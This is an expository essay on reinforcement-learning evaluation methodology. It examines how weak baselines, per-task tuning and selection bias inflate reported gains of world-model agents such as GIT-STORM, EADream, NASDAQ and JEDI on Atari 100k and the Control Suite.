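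The best-known case is SimPLe, the agent introduced with Atari 100k. It learned a model of each game, practised inside it, and scored well ahead of Rainbow, a model-free agent whose usual settings suited 200 million frames of training. With those settings, Rainbow makes one update for every four decisions and waits for 80,000 frames, a fifth of the Atari 100k budget, before it starts learning. Many researchers took SimPLe's lead as evidence that world models learn from less data.

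*When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) introduced DER, a version of Rainbow adapted to the small budget. DER starts learning much earlier, updates after every decision and uses a smaller network. *Do Recent Advancements in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Improve Data Efficiency?* (Kielak, 2020) introduced OTR, which mainly increased the number of updates. Both agents matched or beat SimPLe's median score with far less computation. SimPLe's lead had come largely from being compared with a baseline that barely trained on the data it had.

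DER and OTR then became standard baselines, and the same problem came back. Korkmaz found that most of DrQ's published gain over DER disappeared in a comparison with a dueling agent that used DrQ's settings. A well-tuned baseline can become weak within a year or two, when new agents introduce techniques that would also improve it.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an algorithm gains when researchers tune its hyperparameters separately for each environment instead of using one setting for all. They found that some apparent improvements in variants of PPO may come from a greater reliance on this tuning. Such a variant can be better for researchers who can run a search on every task but worse for everyone else.

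The exploration method of Mete and colleagues adds two settings to an agent. One controls how optimistic the world model is, and the other keeps its predictions from becoming too certain. On a Control Suite task with rare rewards, the agent performed poorly when the first setting was 0.1 and learned nothing when the second was 0.03. Mete and colleagues chose 0.0001 for the first setting. For the second, they chose 0.000003 with DreamerV3 and 0.0003 with STORM, so the best value of a setting can differ by a factor of 100 between two similar agents.

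Only two settings were chosen for the new method, and all the others stayed at the baseline's values. This doesn't necessarily favour the new method, because the baseline's developers found those values for the baseline. To measure the net effect, researchers would have to tune both agents with the same budget.

Hafner and colleagues note that public implementations of PPO vary substantially in performance, so as a baseline for DreamerV3 they chose one with a good reputation. They tuned its batch size, learning rate and exploration setting, and kept these settings fixed across all benchmarks. To check the baseline, they compared it with the published PPO scores on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Their PPO had a normalised mean of 42.8, against 41.2 for the original.

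The means match closely, but scores on individual games can differ widely. Their PPO scored 13.0 on Miner and 4.0 on Plunder, while the original scored 7.6 and 11.2. Each ProcGen score comes from one run, so some of this is noise. A matching aggregate score can show that a baseline is about as strong as it should be, but not that it behaves the same way. Even with this tuning, the same PPO has a mean of only 11% on Atari 100k, because it uses each piece of experience briefly and then discards it, so beating it there is weak evidence for a new agent.

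### Picking the best variant

Tuning also makes the gain look larger than it is. Part of the best variant's score is usually luck, as with the best of several checkpoints, and that part disappears in new runs.

How much of the best variant's lead disappears in new runs depends on the noise. Suppose a researcher tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the standard error of each measured score is 0.04. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The best of the ten measured scores is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a lead of 0.077. Only 0.03² / 0.05², or 36%, of that lead reflects true differences, so new runs would shrink it to about 0.028 on average.

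When Li and colleagues searched for better reinforcement learning algorithms, they picked the highest-scoring variant for each task and then evaluated it again. On seven of nine tasks, it scored lower the second time. This evidence of selection bias is suggestive rather than conclusive, because seven or more drops out of nine would happen about 9% of the time without any bias. An individual score can also rise, as the rewritten DQN's did on MountainCar with more runs.

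Most papers choose among far fewer variants, but they often use the same benchmark to choose a variant and to report its results. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of adding object information to STORM, with mean scores of 107%, 125% and 135%. They chose the highest-scoring version as their proposed agent, OC-STORM, and compared its scores on the same 26 games with those of other agents. If the three versions were equally good and each mean had a standard error of five percentage points, the highest mean would be about four points too high on average. The real differences between the three look larger than that, so the bias is probably smaller. Still, OC-STORM leads the copied DreamerV3 scores by only seven points.

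Lu and colleagues also selected a setting on the test task. They changed the training of world models so that errors around the ball in Pong count for more. For each of five agents, they tried three strengths of this change and kept the one with the highest average Pong score over three runs. TWISTER's runs varied so much that picking the best of three equally good strengths would inflate its score by about five points, and the reported gain was 12 points. For DreamerV3, the same calculation gives a bias of less than one point, against a gain of 5.8. The change therefore seems to help both agents, though TWISTER's gain is probably overstated.

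New runs of the chosen variant remove the luck from its score. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How to Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another, because the best settings can depend on the tuning seeds. But new seeds do not show whether a setting also works on other games, since one that suits the 26 games in Atari 100k will keep its advantage there however often it is rerun. Testing that requires games that were not used for tuning, which is why Castro recommends keeping some aside.

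### Matched comparisons in one codebase

The most convincing comparisons run the new method and the baseline in the same codebase and change one thing. For example, Mete and colleagues built on the official code of DreamerV3 and STORM, so both versions of each agent have the same networks, game settings and evaluation. Any bug or unusual choice in the shared code affects both versions, and much of its effect cancels out when their scores are compared. Sharing code matters more than the absolute score when the gain is a few percent, because reruns of DreamerV3 have differed by more than 20%.

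Matching two agents with separate codebases takes more work and can handicap the baseline. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model-free agent with a version of DreamerV3 changed to make the comparison closer. The researchers lowered the image resolution to 80 by 80 pixels, limited the actions to those each game uses, and reduced the discount factor from 0.997 to 0.99. They also gave DreamerV3 as many updates as the other agent, with smaller batches so that the total amount of training data stayed the same.

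Some of these changes probably help DreamerV3, since it has less to explore with fewer useless actions. The lower discount factor could hurt it in games where rewards come late, because a reward 333 steps away would count for 3.5% of an immediate one instead of 37%. The comparison is a fair test of two agents under the same conditions, but the modified DreamerV3 is no longer the agent its developers tuned. A paper could report the baseline under both its original settings and the matched ones.

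The result of a matched comparison also depends on how good the shared starting point is. A change that improves a weak agent may only repair a flaw that a better-tuned version doesn't have, in which case the gain would shrink or vanish on the better version. The STORM experiments by Mete and colleagues leave this possibility open, because their starting point was far below the published scores.

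Outliers can distort the average even when agents share a codebase. The same researchers' modified DreamerV3 leads the original by 55 percentage points in mean score, but two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for 97% of that lead. Over the other 24 games, the modified agent's mean is 72.0% and the original's is 70.2%, a relative gain of about 2.5%. On Krull, the modified agent's average of 16,816 is more than twice its interquartile mean of 7,213, which suggests that one or two exceptional runs raised the average. The original's interquartile mean on Krull is higher, at 8,737.

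Testing a change on more than one agent gives some protection against a weak or unusual starting point. Zhang and colleagues added their object information to both STORM and DreamerV3 in one framework. STORM's mean rose by 18% and DreamerV3's by 12%, so the benefit does not depend on one agent's flaws. They also split the games by whether the segmentation network could reliably find all the important objects. STORM improved by 26% on the games where the network could and by 3% on the others, as expected if the object information caused the gain. DreamerV3 improved by 12% and 13% on the same two groups, which does not fit that explanation. Part of its gain may have come from something else that changed along with the object information, such as the larger network input.

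## What published gains of a few percent establish

In 2021, papers on the DeepMind Control Suite commonly reported average returns on six tasks after 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and each new algorithm seemed to beat the last. Agarwal and colleagues re-analysed nine of these algorithms. The papers that introduced eight of them had claimed an improvement over at least one of the others. The exception was Dreamer, an earlier version of DreamerV3.

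The re-analysis gave each algorithm a 95% interval for its mean over the six tasks, and most of these intervals overlapped heavily. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often each algorithm would take each place in a ranking. They resampled the runs 200,000 times, ranked the nine algorithms on every task each time, and averaged the results over the tasks. If a new algorithm leads its rival by 20 points on a task and each mean has a standard error of 25 points, the new algorithm would rank higher in only about 71% of the resamples. Most of the nine algorithms did not consistently rank above those their papers claimed to beat.

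The published runs could not establish many of the reported improvements, but some may still be real, because experiments this small usually fail to detect small gains. Agarwal and colleagues went slightly further and concluded that many of the improvements were spurious. Showing that a gain was spurious would take new runs that fail to reproduce it.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimates the probability of improvement for each claimed gain on Procgen, a set of 16 games with random levels, using ten runs of each algorithm per game. The UCB-DrAC paper claimed to beat an algorithm called PLR, but the estimated probability was only 40–50%. Several other claimed improvements had probabilities between 50% and 70%.

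With 16 games and ten runs each, two equally good algorithms would usually give a value between 44% and 56%, so 65% suggests a real gain, but one that is small or missing on some games. It does not mean that the improvement has a 65% chance of being real.

### GIT-STORM's 4% lead on Atari

GIT-STORM, the modified STORM from the previous section, has the kind of lead that many papers report. Meo and colleagues trained it five times on each of the 26 Atari 100k games.

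| Measure | GIT-STORM | DreamerV3 (rerun) | IRIS (copied) | STORM (rerun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 112.6% | 104% | 105% | 94.7% |
| Median | 42.6% | 49% | 29% | 35.7% |
| IQM | 0.522 | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.426 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.528 |

The GIT-STORM paper states that its agent "significantly outperforms the related baselines" by IQM. The agent's lead over DreamerV3 and IRIS is 4%. The paper's text swaps the IQMs of these two baselines, which makes no difference here. Neither the text nor the tables give an interval for any of these scores, so "significantly" has no statistical support.

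The GIT-STORM paper reports a probability of improvement above 0.5 against every baseline, but chance alone can produce that. For two equally good algorithms with N runs each, the estimate on one task has a standard deviation of √((2N + 1) / (12N²)), which is 0.19 for five runs. Averaging over 26 games reduces this to 0.038, so equally good agents would often produce values up to about 0.57. With this many runs and games, 0.57 is a better threshold than 0.5 for judging a reported value.

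The per-game scores in the paper allow several more checks:

- GIT-STORM scores higher than DreamerV3 on 16 of the 26 games. Two equally good agents would produce a result at least this favourable to GIT-STORM about 16% of the time.
- Gopher alone supplies 86% of the lead in mean score. Over the other 25 games, the means are 101.5% for GIT-STORM and 100.2% for DreamerV3.
- The IQM pools individual runs, but the game averages give a rough version of it. A quarter of 26 games is six and a half. Dropping six games at each end gives 0.540 for GIT-STORM and 0.534 for DreamerV3. Dropping six and a half, by giving the two borderline games half weight, gives 0.521 and 0.529, which puts DreamerV3 ahead.
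- The difference between the two agents varies so much from game to game that, if the 26 games are a sample of possible games, the 95% interval for the mean lead of 9 points runs from −15 to +32.

The baselines add more doubt. To match their own agent, Meo and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in half precision, which stores numbers with fewer digits, and got a mean score well below the one in DreamerV3's current paper. Their STORM rerun scored 2,631 on Gopher, against 8,240 in STORM's published results and 9,002 in the rerun by Lu and colleagues. GIT-STORM scored 8,562. Using STORM's published Gopher score would shrink GIT-STORM's lead in mean score from 18 points to 8.

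The experiment does not show whether GIT-STORM is better than DreamerV3 on Atari. The evidence that it improves on STORM is also mixed, since its IQM is 23% higher but it scores higher in 12 games, lower in 13 and the same in one.

### EADream on twenty control tasks

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, trained DreamerV3 to also predict events, the pixels that change markedly between one frame and the next. On ten hard Control Suite tasks with image input, the resulting agent, EADream, averages 723.8 against DreamerV3's 606.3, a gain of 19%. On all 20 tasks, the averages are 800.5 and 739.6, a gain of 8%. The ten easier tasks contribute almost nothing to this gain, with averages of about 877 and 873.

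This lead is more convincing than GIT-STORM's. EADream wins 15 tasks, loses four and ties one. If the two agents were equally good, EADream would have a record at least this good about 1% of the time. Its average lead is 61 points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 116 if the tasks are a sample of possible tasks.

The weak point in EADream's comparison is its DreamerV3 baseline. The baseline scores match those in the Control Suite table by Meo and colleagues to the last digit on every task, so both papers probably copied them from an earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper. The current version reports an average of 786 for the same number of steps, which leaves EADream ahead by 14.5 points, or about 2%. The data show a gain over an older DreamerV3 but are too weak to show one over the current version.

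For Atari 100k, Peng and colleagues ran DreamerV3 themselves, using a popular reimplementation. EADream's mean is 1.290 and DreamerV3's is 1.150, a gain of 12%. But they had tuned EADream's new settings on six of the 26 games, and these six supply nearly the whole gain:

| Games | EADream | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| The six tuning games | 2.501 | 1.901 |
| The other 20 games | 0.927 | 0.925 |

EADream scores higher on 14 of the other 20 games, so it may bring a small gain there that is cancelled out by its losses on games such as Bank Heist and Freeway.

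The tuning experiments also suggest that the 32% gain over DreamerV3 on the six games probably includes some luck, because the chosen settings did much better than the alternatives. The 32% gain came with a threshold of 16 for the change in brightness that counts as an event. Thresholds of 8 and 32 gave gains of 10% and 13%, and the two alternative values for another setting gave 9% and 12%. All of these variants still beat DreamerV3, which supports the idea of predicting events.

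### Small and large gains in NASDAQ

The agent in *NASDAQ* is model-free, but it learns to predict the next observation as an additional task. When the input is a state, meaning a list of positions and speeds, it first rescales the numbers so that they vary by similar amounts. On 28 Control Suite tasks, it averages 805 points from state input, 1.8% more than the 791 of the next-best agent, MR.Q. From images, it averages 606 points, 1.3% more than MR.Q's 598.

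A rough estimate suggests that both leads could be due to noise. If each agent has five runs per task, and the runs vary as much as TD-MPC2's did in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments (a standard deviation of 72 points), the standard error of the difference between two 28-task averages is about 9 points. The 95% interval is then about −3 to 31 points for the 14-point lead and −9 to 25 points for the 8-point lead.

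The reported agent also differs between image and state input. It has a second additional task, predicting the reward over the next few steps, only when its input is images.

| Version | State input | Image input |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ without reward prediction | 805 | 589 |
| NASDAQ with reward prediction | 762 | 606 |
| MR.Q | 791 | 598 |

MR.Q uses the same settings everywhere, and neither version of NASDAQ beats it on both kinds of input. NASDAQ's small leads come partly from choosing the better version for each kind of input. The researchers acknowledge that they have not found a single configuration that works everywhere.

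The paper also reports a gain that is too large to attribute to noise. On the image tasks, the agent averages 422 with neither additional task and 589 when it predicts the next observation, a gain of 40%. The two versions share the same code and differ in one component. The 167-point lead is about 19 standard errors by the estimate above, and it would still exceed six if the runs varied three times as much. On Atari 100k, the same change raises the mean score from 0.38 to 0.86.

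A smaller gain, of about 4%, is also fairly convincing. A simple method rescales the inputs using the mean and standard deviation of every past observation. The new method, SARON, gives more weight to recent episodes and ignores those with unusually low returns. Replacing the simple method with SARON raised the average on the state-input tasks from 773 to 805 in the full agent, and from 713 to 744 in a version with no prediction tasks. These nearly equal gains came from separate runs, and each is more than three standard errors at the assumed noise level.

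The gain may not extend beyond these tasks. On five running and hopping tasks from another suite, SARON scored 2% higher than the simple method in the full agent and 5% lower in the version without prediction tasks.

### JEDI and the cost of a score

Lim and colleagues modified DIAMOND to predict compact codes instead of whole images. They describe the resulting agent, JEDI, as competitive, with a mean score on Atari 100k of 1.450 against DIAMOND's 1.459. The more important result is that one run takes 38 hours instead of 98 on the same type of graphics card. Running times vary much less than scores, so confirming a difference this large does not take many runs.

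The claim of equal quality is less certain. Lim and colleagues tried two batch sizes (the number of examples in each training update) on every game and reported the better result. If the two sizes are equally good and the standard deviation between runs is 30% of the average score, the better of the two five-run averages would be about 8% too high. JEDI's mean with one fixed batch size could then be close to 1.35. Anyone who has to try both sizes on a new game would also need 76 hours instead of 38, which would remove most of the saving.

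JEDI improves most on games where DIAMOND is weak. To show this, Lim and colleagues introduce another aggregate score, based on the harmonic mean:

Har-HNS = 1 / average of [1 / (human-normalised score + 0.1)]

This measure gives the weakest games far more influence. Raising a game from 0.02 to 0.03 counts roughly 80 times as much as raising one from 1.00 to 1.01. By this measure, JEDI leads DIAMOND by 0.377 to 0.319, or 18%. The JEDI paper reasonably presents the measure as a supplementary description, but adds it because JEDI's results had a different pattern across games. A measure chosen after seeing where an agent does well can describe the pattern but can't confirm it. Confirming it would require another group to apply the same measure to new games or new runs.

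### Five conclusions from a higher score

Readers can draw very different conclusions from the same higher score, and some need much more evidence than others.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These runs scored higher | Correct arithmetic and the same scoring rules for both agents |
| The algorithm's expected score on these tasks is higher | An interval for the difference that excludes zero, from new runs of the final version and of a current baseline |
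| It will score higher on other tasks | Tests on many tasks that nobody used for tuning |
| The named component is the cause | Two versions in one codebase that differ only in that component, with equal tuning |
| The world model is better | A test of the world model apart from the agent that trained with it |

GIT-STORM's lead over DreamerV3 on Atari supports only the first conclusion, and only for the rerun baseline. EADream's lead on the Control Suite supports both conclusions, for an older version of DreamerV3.

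It is hard to predict from one benchmark whether a gain will carry over to other tasks. GIT-STORM's mean score was 8% higher than DreamerV3's on Atari, but 40% lower on the 20 Control Suite tasks that Meo and colleagues also tested (442 against 740). GIT-STORM's advantage over the original STORM carried over much better. STORM averaged only 214.5 on the control tasks, and GIT-STORM beat it on 17 of the 20. Peng and colleagues tuned EADream's settings on Atari and used them unchanged on the Control Suite, so its gain there can't come from tuning on those tasks.

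Showing that one component caused a gain takes a close look at what else changed. EADream differs from DreamerV3 in more than event prediction. It predicts the next image where DreamerV3 reconstructs the current one, and it uses a method from an earlier agent, HarmonyDream, to balance the parts of the training objective. HarmonyDream is therefore a closer baseline, and EADream's advantage over it is smaller:

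| Measure on Atari 100k | DreamerV3 | HarmonyDream | EADream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.150 | 1.200 | 1.290 |
| Median | 0.575 | 0.634 | 0.651 |
| IQM | 0.521 | 0.561 | 0.593 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.501 | 0.473 | 0.474 |

By mean, the gain falls from 12% to 7.5%. By optimality gap, it disappears.

Peng and colleagues also removed components one at a time. Without event prediction, the mean over the six tuning games fell by about 0.4, out of a total gain of 0.6 over DreamerV3. An agent with only the change in image prediction scored 1.951, against DreamerV3's 1.901. Event prediction therefore seems to cause most of the gain on those games. Adding it to a different agent, Simulus, raised the mean over all 26 games from 1.609 to 1.818, which suggests that its benefit does not depend on one agent's design. But these experiments can't show how large the effect is on games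 not used for tuning.

Meo and colleagues tested the effect of removing GIT-STORM's new prediction method on only three Atari games and three control tasks, with three runs each. Scores fell on all six, but the games did not include Gopher, which accounts for most of GIT-STORM's lead over DreamerV3.

### Strong agents with weak world models

Papers on world-model agents often treat a higher score as evidence of a better world model. Meo and colleagues support this with a direct measure, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of predicted and real videos, with lower values being better. GIT-STORM's FVD is lower than STORM's on Hero and Freeway but higher on Boxing. Its average across the three Atari games is higher, at 672 against 648, although Meo and colleagues write that it is lower.

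The comparison is also unfair because each world model had to predict real videos of its own agent playing. An agent that plays in a more varied way produces videos that are harder to predict. A fairer test would have both models predict the same recorded games.

The experiment by Lu and colleagues described earlier is a more direct test. They trained a new agent from scratch inside the frozen world model of an existing one. On Pong, they did this for five agents, each time with the original agent's learning method. The new agents then played the real game, where returns range from −21 to 21.

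| Agent | Original agent | New agent trained in the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five original agents won comfortably, but all five new agents lost badly. STORM's agent beat DreamerV3's by 24 points, yet new agents could not learn to play from either frozen model, so an agent's score was a poor guide to the quality of its world model.

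The pattern extends across Atari 100k, where the other four agents' scores drop on 22 to 26 of the 26 games. The Pong results come from one training run per agent, with 20 evaluation episodes, so the order of the new agents in the table is uncertain. DIAMOND's scores varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 12.6.

Lu and colleagues had a separate player, trained in the real Pong, act inside each model to see what was wrong with it. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's, and the ball did not bounce off the paddle properly in TWISTER's. The models had produced consistent images for their original agents because each agent had learned together with its model and mostly visited situations the model had been trained on.

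A poor world model may still produce a good agent because, in normal training, the model only has to be accurate near what the agent is currently doing, and new data keep correcting it. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models at earlier points while the agents kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results followed no clear pattern. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of the gap.

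A failure inside a frozen model also depends partly on the learning method. STORM's new agents scored 0 on 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play scores about 10,780. An agent that does far worse than random has probably got stuck repeating a useless action, and a more robust learning method might have scored higher with the same model.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained five world model designs on the same 100,000 recorded steps of Pong, then trained agents inside each model with one standard learning method. For each design, they compared a normal model with one that had the extra weight on errors around the ball described in the previous section. The extra weight raised the real Pong score by 6 to 12 points in four of the five designs, although the scores still ranged from −13.4 to −1.0. Because the data and learning method were the same, the world model is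 the likely cause of a difference within one design. As the previous section explained, the gains may be somewhat too large. A paper that claims a better world model could use this test alongside the usual agent scores.

### Explaining and ranking

Confirming a small gain takes a lot of evidence, so researchers could follow the advice of Jordan and Castro, described earlier, and put more effort into explaining how algorithms work than into ranking them.

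*NASDAQ* shows how an experiment can explain an agent's poor results and suggest a fix. The researchers started from OFENet, an older agent that also predicts its next observation and does badly on some difficult tasks. They measured its prediction error on six tasks and found that it was at most 0.16 on four of them, but 139 on a humanoid task and 272 on one with a running dog. They then split the error by input and found that a few inputs with a wide range of values caused most of it. They concluded that the agent was learning to predict those few inputs and neglecting the rest, and that rescaling the inputs should solve the problem.

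Their own results only partly support this explanation. Rescaling raised OFENet's average over 28 control tasks from 567 to 587, which closes only a small part of its gap to MR.Q's 791. It helped much more in a version of NASDAQ that makes no predictions, raising the average from 593 to 744. That version has no prediction error to balance, so much of the benefit must come from something else. Perhaps neural networks learn more easily when all their inputs are on a similar scale.

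This finding is more useful than NASDAQ's 1.8% lead over MR.Q, even though its cause is uncertain. Other researchers can rescale their own agents' inputs and see whether it helps. The experiments also show which question to study next.

Benchmarks still have important advantages. A researcher who designs a small experiment to explain an algorithm can choose a setting that suits it, often without meaning to, while a shared set of tasks makes this harder. Results from small experiments can also be due to chance, and they may not hold for large agents. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a varied set of tasks can reveal an algorithm's weaknesses and steer researchers towards promising methods. For example, GIT-STORM performed poorly on the Control Suite, a weakness that Atari scores alone would not have revealed. Explanatory work can need benchmarks too. The results from frozen world models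 would be much less convincing if Lu and colleagues had tested only Pong.

Benchmarks also measure large improvements well. SimPLe's mean score on Atari 100k was 33% of human performance, and the version of Simulus with event prediction reaches 182%. Noise could not plausibly explain that difference, and an experiment about how one component works would not have measured it.

Small gains can add up, which is the hardest point for critics of ranking to answer. Ten real gains of 3% would multiply to about 34%, and researchers who ignored every gain too small to confirm would miss them all. But the gains only add up if they are real, and the 2021 re-analysis suggests that many published ones may not be. Researchers could compare the original agent with the version that has all ten changes. Detecting a 34% gain takes roughly 130 times fewer runs than detecting a 3% gain, so this comparison could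 show whether the changes together improved the agent, even if each gain was too small to confirm.
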